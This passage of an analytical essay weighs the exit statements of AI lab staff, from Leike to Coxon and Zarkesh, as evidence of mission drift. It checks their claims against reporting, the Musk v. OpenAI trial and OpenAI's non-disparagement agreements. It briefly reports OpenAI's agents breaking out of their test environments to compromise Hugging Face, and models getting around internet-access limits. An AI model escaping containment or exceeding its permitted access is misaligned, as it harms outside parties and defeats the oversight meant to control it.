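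Only one passage in Sharma's letter could bear on drift. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself, in the wider society, and within the organisation, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* presented this as suggesting that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles, and set it beside the company's acceptance of money from authoritarian regimes and its work with the Department of Defense and Palantir. Those deals may well be evidence of drift, but Sharma's letter doesn't mention them, and facing pressure doesn't show that the company gave in to it.

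Someone leaving almost any organisation with high ideals could write a letter like this. If such letters are, at a guess, a quarter more common at companies that are drifting than at those that aren't, an observer who put the chance of drift at 30% would raise it to about 35% after reading one.

In a footnote to the letter, Sharma said he had written about these pressures "in greater detail" in two internal documents, one of them called *Strengthening our safety mission via internal transparency and accountability*. He wrote that he wanted to share them but confidentiality agreements prevented it. So the vagueness of his public statement doesn't show that he had nothing specific to say. He had raised his concerns inside Anthropic before leaving, and may have been much more pointed there than in the letter.

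Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for Sharma's work and pointed out that he hadn't been its head of safety or in charge of its broader safeguards. Press accounts often blurred the distinction. Il Sole 24 Ore, for example, later called him Anthropic's "head of security".

### Coxon's thread

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, reached more people than all the other departures combined. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reported that it drew over 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's thread and about a million for Sharma's letter.

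Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, but ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) introduces him as "a former safety researcher". He spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly at OpenAI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months.

The thread is mostly about the technology and the race to build it. Coxon warned of systems that could hack anything and acquire real power and resources. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post that goes through the thread, quotes his view that a solution "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Coxon didn't think a private company should make such a decision on everyone's behalf. He urged other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or "take this moment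 to call for different conditions". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reported that he was leaving the industry altogether.

Coxon came closest to a factual claim about the companies when he described how their leaders talk. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Some of his colleagues publicly supported his account of how worried people at Anthropic are. If he was right, the companies have been less than frank with the public, which is a fault but is drift only if they used to be franker.

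Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck News, told Fortune (2026) that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle on either OpenAI or Anthropic", because he had revealed nothing about their practices that wasn't already public. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that people in the industry sometimes used excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China to justify pushing ahead.

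It is therefore odd to cite his resignation as proof that Anthropic has drifted. He was a critic who had given up his Anthropic shares and had every reason to mention a broken promise if he knew of one, but he said he hadn't seen the company compromise. If anything, this counts slightly in Anthropic's favour, though not by much, since someone four months into a job on pretraining might not hear that another team had shortened a safety test.

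His sacrifice was also smaller than some readers thought, because he still held equity in OpenAI. His equity is no reason to doubt him, since he criticised both companies and a slower race would probably cost OpenAI's shareholders money too.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded to the Associated Press, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Anthropic later told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, while OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets, as paddo recounts.

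Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, largely agreed with Coxon. On September 12 he published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes his argument that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

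Amodei and Coxon still differed over what to do. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", while Coxon was open to a temporary ban on progress in capabilities. Amodei's agreement with Coxon about the danger didn't commit him to Coxon's remedy, and paddo concludes that it "cost nothing and changed nothing". That seems too harsh as a general verdict on Anthropic's conduct that autumn, because Shaya Zarkesh, a critic who had also just left, credited the company with real sacrifices.

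Lichtenberg attributes the size of Coxon's audience mostly to timing, since the public had turned against data centres that year, and to the way beliefs spread through repetition. A false warning can spread this way as easily as a true one, so the size of the audience doesn't show whether Coxon was right.

### Zarkesh's letter

Zarkesh argued much more directly that Anthropic had drifted from its mission, but far fewer people noticed. He wasn't safety staff either. He joined in October 2024 to research how models can learn to operate computers, and rose to lead an internal research infrastructure team. He left around the end of August 2026 and published his reasons on November 26, a week after Anthropic's shares began trading.

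*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) starts from Anthropic's founding premise, which Zarkesh thinks was sincere, that the world would be better off if the people building AGI understood its risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. He argues that people who believe this of themselves can easily justify compromises that keep Anthropic ahead, because they see it as the company most likely to do good. He was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that might let Anthropic fall behind.

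He describes the resulting change in stages. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on capabilities at all. It then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Eventually it came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as desirable. Alongside this history he gives two examples of safety policies that he says gave way to competition:

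- Anthropic removed its commitment to pause its own progress in capabilities, even if rivals carried on, under certain conditions.
- It had decided to stop offering "zero data retention", an arrangement under which it doesn't store business customers' exchanges with its models, and then reversed that decision.

The letter links to outside accounts of both, so readers don't have to take his word for them. The changes fit the definition of drift quite well, because they have a direction and Zarkesh describes what the company did before. His explanation is closer to a criticism of the founding theory. If he is right, Anthropic drifted because it took its purpose seriously, and replacing its leaders with equally sincere people wouldn't help much.

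Zarkesh also gives Anthropic a lot of credit for its alignment research, its work on regulation, and some recent decisions that involved sacrifices, including delaying its next big training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety. He nonetheless finds it hard to justify the company's overall effect on the world. He thinks it has sped up the race and made cooperation harder through its hostility towards China and its competitors. He praises OpenAI, which had just published measurements of how well its underlying models predict text. Labs usually guard such figures closely, and he saw the release as a conciliatory gesture that might help rivals agree on a pace.

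Zarkesh's letter came three months after he quit. He spent much of that time in hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media, and was surprised by how much his views shifted. The letter is therefore a better guide to what he thought in late November than to why he quit in August. But he believes he could see his biases clearly only once he was away from colleagues who shared them. If that is common, statements people make on the day they leave may understate their eventual criticism.

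### Departures without a complaint

Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in early February 2026 to become Head of Preparedness at OpenAI. His departure got far less attention than Sharma's that same month. In his announcement, quoted by VKTR, he warned of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" from AI and wrote that there was a lot of work to do, but he did not criticize Anthropic. He more likely moved because a big job came up than because he had lost confidence in Anthropic. Observers treated Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic two years earlier as a verdict on OpenAI, but few people would apply the same reasoning to Scandinaro's. Two other Anthropic researchers, Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur, also left in early 2026, saying they wanted to start something new.

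Outside the safety teams, the reasons for leaving could be more personal. In *Saying Goodbye*, an Anthropic employee writing as mellogood, who worked with the brand and web teams, describes leaving in 2026 after two years because of burnout. The writer praises the company for growing without losing its culture. By then, mellogood had been there longer than 86.5% of full-time staff, which suggests that few people at Anthropic could compare its present conduct with its past from memory.

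At Google, the best-known case is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who left in May 2023 to speak freely. Lichtenberg reports that Hinton put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Hinton also wrote that Google had acted very responsibly. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, responded that the company remained committed to a responsible approach. Hinton gave a grave warning about AI without complaining about his employer.

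Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI with Elon Musk, left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would back AI safety research, among other things. He spoke warmly of his time at xAI, and Musk publicly thanked him for helping to build the company.

### The cases side by side

In the table, the delay runs from a person's departure to their first substantial public explanation.

| Person, company and date of leaving | Role | Safety staff? | Delay | Main complaint | Checkable claim | Next step |
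|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google, May 2023 | AI researcher | No | None | AI may be catastrophic; none about Google | None | Public speaking |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | Governance researcher | Yes | Weeks | OpenAI won't act responsibly around AGI | It abandoned a 2022 plan for handling risks | AI Futures Project |
| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI, May 2024 | Chief scientist, Superalignment co-lead | Yes | None | None | None | Safe Superintelligence |
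| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Head of alignment | Yes | One day | Products came before safety | His team ran short of computing power | Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI, October 2024 | Senior adviser for AGI readiness | Yes | None | No lab is ready; too many limits on publishing | OpenAI restricted his publications | Independent policy work, then AVERI |
| Rosie Campbell, OpenAI, November 2024 | Policy researcher | Yes | None | Unsettling changes and lost colleagues | OpenAI dissolved her team | Eleos AI |
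| Steven Adler, OpenAI, November 2024 | Safety researcher | Yes | Two months | The race to AGI is too risky | None at first; later, missing evidence on mental health | Independent writing |
| Igor Babuschkin, xAI, August 2025 | Co-founder and engineer | No | None | None | None | Investment firm |
| Dylan Scandinaro, Anthropic, February 2026 | Safety researcher | Yes | None | None about Anthropic | None | OpenAI |
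| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Head of Safeguards Research | Yes | None | The world is in peril; values come under pressure | None in public | Writing and poetry |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Researcher on pricing and policy | Partly | Two days | Ads in ChatGPT | A forecast that OpenAI will break its own rules on ads | Harvard fellowship |
| Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI, March 2026 | Head of hardware and robotics | No | None | A rushed defence agreement | OpenAI announced it before defining safeguards | A break, then robotics |
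| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Pretraining researcher | No | None | Both labs are racing recklessly | Leaders are more afraid in private | Left the industry |
| Shaya Zarkesh, Anthropic, August 2026 | Head of a research infrastructure team | No | Three months | Anthropic compromises to stay ahead | It dropped a pause commitment and reversed a data policy | Writing essays |

Eight of the fourteen people who left were clearly safety staff, and six of those eight came from OpenAI. The most specific charges against Anthropic come from Zarkesh, who ran infrastructure. Of the five people who left with some criticism in 2026, three (Kalinowski, Coxon and Zarkesh) had jobs outside safety. A record of safety departures alone would omit these three, but counting them as safety staff would more than double the true number for that year.

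Few of the safety staff had an obvious commercial reason to criticise their former employer. Kokotajlo, Brundage, Campbell and Adler went into nonprofit or independent work, and Sharma turned to writing. Leike, Sutskever and Scandinaro went to other AI labs, but only Leike criticised the company he had left.

The table lists known cases and is not a sample. It includes people who published something that others noticed, which favours famous researchers, dramatic wording and companies that reporters follow closely. It is also incomplete. Those missing include Joshua Achiam, who left OpenAI in July 2026, and David Robinson, who left in October. The table therefore can't show what share of departing safety staff are critical, or whether that share is higher at OpenAI than at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The six safety departures from OpenAI, compared with two from Anthropic, could reflect worse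 conduct at OpenAI, but they could equally reflect that OpenAI is older and has more former employees.

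## Whether the claims in exit statements were later confirmed

Jan Leike's complaint about computing power is the easiest exit claim to test, because OpenAI had promised a specific amount. Most of the others have to be tested against less precise evidence. A claim is confirmed if documents or other witnesses support it, partly confirmed if they support only some of it, and contradicted if they show it is wrong. It is untestable if outsiders can't currently check it. Repeating a claim under oath makes it more credible but doesn't add a second witness.

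### The promised fifth

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, mostly time on specialised chips. The promised share may have been worth more than a billion dollars.

Four days after Leike's thread, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20%. About six people familiar with the team's work told him that its compute came from an ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute between budget meetings, but executives routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. The team still published some research, though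 one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

Almost two years later, in April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker (quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*) that the team's real share was between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, according to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. A researcher added that most of this compute was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

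OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn. In their public reply to Leike, Altman and Brockman put more weight on testing the models OpenAI was building than on theoretical work about controlling future ones. That priority might explain a smaller budget for Superalignment, but their reply doesn't mention one. OpenAI disputed the New Yorker's report that researchers believed it was saving its better hardware for profitable work, but the denial, as thezvi quotes it, doesn't address the 1% to 2% figure.

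Nobody has published the team's actual chip allocations, so both articles depend on what people remembered or had seen. The New Yorker's four sources may overlap with Kahn's six, and either group could include Leike, so they can't be counted as ten independent sources. The sources were also close to the team, and most teams feel short of resources.

The percentages may not be comparable either. OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, while the New Yorker's figure seems to be a share of the company's total compute, which was probably growing. If the total had doubled, 2% of it would equal 4% of the July 2023 amount. The total would have had to grow tenfold for 2% of it to equal the promised 20%.

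That calculation assumes OpenAI owed the team the full fifth from the start. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how the company would calculate the share. The promise could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. If it meant 5% a year, a team with 2% of the total compute would have been on schedule once that total had grown two and a half times. If most of the compute was due in the fourth year, OpenAI hadn't yet broken its promise in May 2024, although it had just disbanded the team that was supposed to receive the compute.

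Leike's own claim is still confirmed, because he said only that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Five of Kahn's sources backed him, and the refused requests are fairly direct evidence. OpenAI also very likely broke its pledge, since Murati's reported remark would be strange if the company had been on schedule.

It is less clear whether the shortage shows mission drift. Kahn's five sources said it got worse after November 2023, when the board tried and failed to remove Altman. Sutskever, who had voted for the removal, never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Another source said the team had faced the shortage from the beginning. Both accounts could be true, but if the team never had the compute, OpenAI broke a promise rather than abandoned something it used to do.

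### Products and safety checks

Leike also said that safety had lost out to products. Some evidence on this comes from the spring 2026 trial in Oakland, California, of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Musk, who had helped fund OpenAI as a nonprofit, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich insiders.

Murati gave the most specific testimony on safety procedures. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. She said she did not think he was telling the truth. This supports Leike, and Murati is a useful witness because she was one of the executives who had refused his team's requests. Much of her other testimony was about Altman's character. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed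 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her concern about him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". This is weaker evidence of drift, because a chief executive can be dishonest with colleagues without changing the company's mission.

Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI's AGI readiness team in 2024, testified for Musk. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she described the company as becoming less focused on research and more focused on commercial products. OpenAI's lawyers asked whether she understood how much computing power AI development required, presumably to suggest that OpenAI needed its commercial deals to pursue its mission. She agreed that commercial products needed that computing power but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her testimony is consistent with her exit statement, which is expected because both are her own account.

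Several other witnesses rejected the claim that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments for profit, including Joshua Achiam, then the company's chief futurist (Miller, 2026, *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*). Achiam testified that Musk had once called him a "jackass" for questioning Musk's commitment to safety. He had spent years on safety research, so he was well placed to judge, but he still worked for OpenAI when he testified.

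The jury sided with OpenAI (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, 2026, *Live updates*). The verdict does not show that Leike and Campbell were wrong, because Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers that "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

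Stronger support for Leike's broad claim came from outside the courtroom, more than two years after he left. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their testing environments and compromised Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Months earlier, two employees had told executives by email that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The workers said the company added no further security protocols. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries the report by The New York Times, which saw the messages.

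OpenAI may have started shortening its safety testing earlier. In April 2025, Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, relayed a Financial Times report that the company had cut testing from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson said that its safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that descriptions of reduced testing weren't very fair.

Before GPT-4's launch in 2023, Microsoft released an early version in India without completing a required safety review, and the New Yorker reported that Altman didn't mention this to OpenAI's board during hours of briefings. This supports the idea that products took priority over safety rules, but it happened before OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, so the careful culture that Leike thought the company had lost may never have been very strong. His claim is partly confirmed, because there is good evidence that product deadlines sometimes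 took priority over safety procedures but much less evidence that this was a change from earlier practice.

Daniel Kokotajlo's charge that OpenAI betrayed its 2022 plan for handling long-term risks was also partly confirmed. OpenAI did introduce a Preparedness Framework in late 2023 for tracking catastrophic risks from its models. Former safety researcher Steven Adler was happy overall with the second version, released in April 2025, but noted that it dropped a promise to test models after extra training in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. Kokotajlo said the plan also involved regulation, and OpenAI's record there is worse. According to the publication Obsolete, OpenAI and Google lobbied hard in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill that would have turned some of the companies' voluntary commitments into law.

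### Anthropic's removed pledge

Shaya Zarkesh said Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause because it was afraid of falling behind. Anthropic confirms most of this. In February 2026 it dropped its safety policy's pledge to stop developing its models if it couldn't control their risks. The company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and everyone would be less safe, according to *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times.

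The same explanation supports part of Jacob Coxon's thread. He wrote that people at Anthropic felt they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly. The company had made nearly the same argument seven months earlier.

People disagree more about what the removal means than about whether it happened. Anthropic can argue that its purpose hasn't changed and that the old pledge would have defeated it, since a pause that only helps reckless competitors protects nobody. But the pledge committed Anthropic to stop under at least one stated condition, whatever its rivals did. Without it, the argument for staying ahead applies however dangerous the models become. The removal therefore looks like drift in the company's commitments. It is weaker evidence of drift in its conduct, which would have changed only if Anthropic then built a model that the pledge would have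 stopped.

Zarkesh's other example, zero data retention, is harder to count as drift because Anthropic's reversal restored its original policy.

### Claims that did worse

Few exit claims have clearly proved false, and the clearest case is a wrong date. According to The Mendocino Voice's account of the trial, Campbell testified that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband both her team and Superalignment. But OpenAI had already disbanded Superalignment in May of that year. She may have misremembered, or the reporter may have misunderstood her, but the mistake doesn't affect her main point.

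In his farewell, Ilya Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI. Nobody can test that forecast yet, but it is hard to reconcile with his earlier views. In 2023 he had said that Altman shouldn't be the one with "the finger on the button" for AGI, according to Karen Hao's reporting, quoted in Fortune (2025). He had also compiled about 70 pages of Slack messages to show the board why Altman and Brockman shouldn't be running the company. According to Tech Brew, one of his memos begins with a list of Altman's alleged habits, the first of which is "Lying". Sutskever may have changed his mind, since he publicly regretted his part in Altman's firing. Still, his polite farewell is probably very weak evidence that all was well at OpenAI.

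Coxon's claims were only partly confirmed. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, publicly agreed that they believe this, but he put the risk at more than 10% over the next ten years, a longer period than Coxon's. Hubinger stated his fears on X, which slightly weakens Coxon's complaint that senior people tone theirs down in public. Coxon also accused both companies of racing straight to superintelligence, but a month earlier, in August, OpenAI had stopped training its latest models for two weeks after a major security failure. That was a small slowdown, but it means the accusation was not quite accurate.

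Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet to ensure that an AI more capable than people would obey them. This supports Miles Brundage's 2024 statement that no frontier lab was ready for AGI, at least as it applies to Anthropic.

Zoë Hitzig's warning that OpenAI would eventually break its own advertising rules can't be tested yet. By early December 2026 the company had been running ads for less than ten months, and her forecast is hard to refute because it has no deadline. If ads still don't influence answers and advertisers still can't see conversations once ads bring in a large part of OpenAI's revenue, that should count against her forecast.

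Mrinank Sharma's claim that people at Anthropic faced pressure to set aside what mattered most is also untestable unless someone publishes the internal documents he mentioned. His letter didn't mention the pledge that Anthropic removed in the same month, so the removal doesn't clearly support his claim. The claim is so vague that almost any later decision could seem to confirm it.

| Person | Claim | Verdict | Was the matter already public? |
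|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | His team struggled for compute | Confirmed | No |
| Leike | Safety lost out to products | Partly confirmed | Partly |
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI abandoned its 2022 plan | Partly confirmed | Mostly not |
| Sutskever | OpenAI will build safe AGI | Untestable | Not applicable |
| Brundage | No frontier lab is ready for AGI | Partly confirmed | Partly |
| Campbell | OpenAI dissolved the AGI readiness team | Confirmed | Yes |
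| Campbell, in court | Superalignment closed at the end of 2024 | Contradicted | Yes |
| Hitzig | OpenAI will break its rules on ads | Untestable so far | The ads were; the breach is a forecast |
| Sharma | Anthropic's values come under pressure | Untestable | No |
| Coxon | AI builders fear for human survival | Partly confirmed | Yes |
| Zarkesh | Anthropic dropped its pause pledge to stay competitive | Confirmed | Yes |

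### Before or after the news

A confirmed claim isn't necessarily informative. If someone resigns over a policy the company has already announced, outsiders learn only that an insider objects to it, and perhaps how strongly.

When Leike posted his thread in May 2024, the public knew about the 20% pledge but not that his team was short of compute. The thread gave reporters a reason to ask about the shortage. Kahn's article followed within days, and the New Yorker's figure within two years.

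The 2020 departures were even earlier, but they gave outsiders no useful evidence at the time. Dario Amodei's notes, which the New Yorker obtained, describe a dispute over the "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's charter, under which OpenAI would stop competing with a rival that came closer to building AGI safely and help it instead. Amodei made the clause his top safety demand during negotiations with Microsoft in 2019, then found that the deal let Microsoft block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. In his account, Altman denied that the provision existed even as Amodei read it aloud. Altman doesn't remember this, and Amodei now runs a competitor, so his notes aren't neutral. But he had a specific complaint about drift more than a year before OpenAI announced his exit, in a friendly notice that gave no hint of it.

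Most of the 2026 exit statements followed events that were already public. Zarkesh published his letter nine months after Anthropic removed its pledge. By the time Coxon resigned, more than 1,000 people in the industry, including Amodei, had already called for a coordinated slowdown.

David Robinson, who had led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, is perhaps the clearest case. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he left in late September 2026 and wrote in the Atlantic on October 3 that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough". He blamed a culture of rushing from launch to launch more than any missing rule. OpenAI said it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. The Chinese business outlet Yicai's *OpenAI安全系统团队负责人辞职* (2026) reports that Robinson cited earlier incidents in which agents ran unexpectedly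 or models got around limits on internet access. The Hugging Face breach had been public since July, and International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026) had covered a Senate investigation of OpenAI by September 10. The emails about monitoring became public four days before his essay.

Robinson's essay still has some value because he had spent three and a half years at OpenAI. Outsiders could see that the company's safeguards had failed, but he could better judge whether this was bad luck or a result of how the company worked. The emails make his explanation more plausible, though his essay is not a second discovery of the same problem.

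Companies now get far more scrutiny than in 2020, which may partly explain why recent exit statements lag behind public reporting. With more reporters and investigators looking, a serious failure is more likely to become public before anyone resigns over it. Exit statements would then be less useful as early warnings, even if departing staff were just as honest and well informed as before.

### Exits and the closure of safety teams

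Observers often cite the closure of safety teams, along with departures, as evidence of drift. OpenAI closed three such teams between 2024 and 2026, and the order of events differed each time.

After Sutskever and Leike resigned, OpenAI told the remaining members of the Superalignment team, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. The resignations probably helped cause the closure, since keeping the team would have meant finding new leaders for a group that was already losing arguments about resources. So counting the two resignations and the closure as three separate signs of drift would exaggerate the evidence. OpenAI's refusals to give the team compute are better evidence because they came before the resignations and don't depend on them.

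There was also a reasonable case for the closure, because researchers who work beside the people building a model may have more influence over it than a separate team with no chips. OpenAI said it had folded the researchers into its wider research organisation. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes contrasts this with keeping them isolated, but grants that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority.

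OpenAI closed its AGI readiness team when Brundage left and moved the team's work into other departments. The closure then led Campbell to resign. She testified that team members could look for other jobs inside the company, but she didn't see any that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do. Her resignation is therefore mainly evidence about the closure's effects.

Of the three teams, the mission alignment team offers the strongest evidence of a company decision, because no well-known departure prompted its closure. OpenAI created the team under Achiam in September 2024 to keep the company's work in line with its mission, and dissolved it in February 2026, saying the staff would continue similar work. Achiam became chief futurist. *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (吕, 2026) describes that post as nominal, with no power to review products before launch. In July, five months after the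 team closed, he announced that he was leaving and said there was no specific reason. His exit statement was therefore a late sign of the change and didn't name it as a cause.

The leadership of a safety team can also change without anyone leaving the company, and a list of exits would miss such changes. OpenAI removed Aleksander Mądry as head of Preparedness in July 2024 and moved him to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in 2025 to become what he called "an intern" on a healthcare team. The company then spread preparedness work across several teams, under a committee called the Safety Advisory Group. However, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as Head of Preparedness in 2026, so the lack of a permanent head was temporary.

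Some of OpenAI's later decisions are evidence against drift. In September 2026 its foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed to its board Paul Christiano, one of the safety researchers whose exit had worried LessWrong commenters in early 2021. *OpenAI Report Card*, a site critical of the company, notes that an agreement with California's attorney general required OpenAI to add a director of this kind, and says the timing looks more like public relations than good governance. That may be right, but OpenAI could have met the requirement by appointing someone much less likely to object.

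### Which claims get checked

Three of the eleven claims are confirmed, four are partly confirmed, and only one, about a date, is contradicted. These results may overstate how reliable people who leave in protest are, because the claims are not a random sample and journalists had more reason to pursue some than others. They had more reason to pursue Leike's, for example, because he was famous, he was writing about a promise that included a specific number, and several colleagues were willing to talk.

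A confirmed claim also makes a better story than a refuted one. Suppose departing staff make 20 specific claims, of which 10 are true. Reporters confirm six of the true ones. They also discover that several of the false ones are wrong, but report only one, because a former employee's mistake is rarely news. Readers then see six confirmed claims and one refuted, a success rate of 86%, when the real rate is 50%.

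The trial has a similar problem. Musk runs a rival AI company, and his lawyers called witnesses like Campbell because they expected the testimony to help his case. OpenAI's lawyers could call their own witnesses, so the testimony is better evidence than an unanswered complaint, but neither side had much reason to call a former employee whose claims were only partly right.

This bias also affects comparisons between companies. The lawsuit and the New Yorker's documents revealed much about OpenAI, including private notes and sworn statements by former executives. Sharma's internal memos at Anthropic are still private, and the best-known departure from Google, Geoffrey Hinton's, involved no complaint about the company, so there was nothing to check. If exit claims about OpenAI have been confirmed more often, that is partly because many more people have had the means and motive to check them.

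## Non-disparagement agreements and the statements that are missing

Every claim tested so far came from someone who was free to speak or took the risk of speaking anyway. Until May 2024, most people who left OpenAI had probably signed a contract promising never to criticise the company. They couldn't mention the contract either, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee who said nothing was content or had been silenced.

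### How OpenAI's exit agreement worked

Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the agreement on May 17, 2024, the day Jan Leike posted his thread, and published many of the documents five days later. For people who left with equity from 2019 onwards, it worked roughly like this:

1. OpenAI's equity terms required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose the units that had already vested. A general release is normally just a promise by each side not to sue the other, so employees who read this clause had little reason to worry.
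2. On leaving, they received a much longer contract. It barred them for life from criticising OpenAI, and also from recruiting its staff or interfering with its relationships with investors, suppliers and others.
3. They had to keep the terms secret "now and forever". Piper wrote, in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, that even acknowledging the agreement violated it.
4. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. A breach also made them liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", according to the excerpts in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on LessWrong.

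People who signed OpenAI's agreement got nothing new in return, only the equity they had already earned. In an ordinary severance deal, a company offers a few weeks' or months' extra pay for a promise not to complain, and anyone who would rather talk can turn the money down. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

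OpenAI also gave departing employees little time to decide whether to sign. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper's finding that in two cases the papers expired after seven days. When one person asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was just going by the book.

Most people signed the agreements. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, with nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After another former employee refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat, telling him he couldn't take part in future tender offers unless he signed. He would have kept his units but had no practical way to sell them.

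Sam Altman apologised on May 18. He wrote that OpenAI had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and wouldn't do so if people declined to sign. He said of the clause that threatened clawbacks, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." But the documents Piper published four days later included incorporation papers that Altman had signed in April 2023. Those papers gave OpenAI wide discretion to cancel former employees' equity or stop them from selling it.

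Gizmodo took the signatures to suggest that Altman knew about the provision. They don't prove that he did, since chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely, but these papers governed a large part of his employees' pay. In April 2025 a former employee, Todor Markov, also disputed Altman's account in a court declaration, in a case that Fortune covered. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month before the story came out.

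The agreement is only weak evidence of mission drift. OpenAI had been asking people to sign lifelong non-disparagement terms since at least 2017, when it was purely a nonprofit and had no equity to threaten. It added the threat to equity in 2019, when it created the for-profit arm. So OpenAI had wanted to limit criticism from early on, and equity later let it apply more pressure.

### The release and its exceptions

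On May 23, 2024, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says the release covered "a majority" of past employees. It did not cover mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the person who left.

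In a comment on the LessWrong post, Piper wrote that this exception applied to Ilya Sutskever and probably Anthropic's leaders, whose departures are discussed above. If Sutskever had such an agreement or was negotiating one when he wrote his farewell, his warm words about OpenAI's future are hardly evidence at all. Mutual promises might also help explain why the group that left around the end of 2020 published so little about its reasons.

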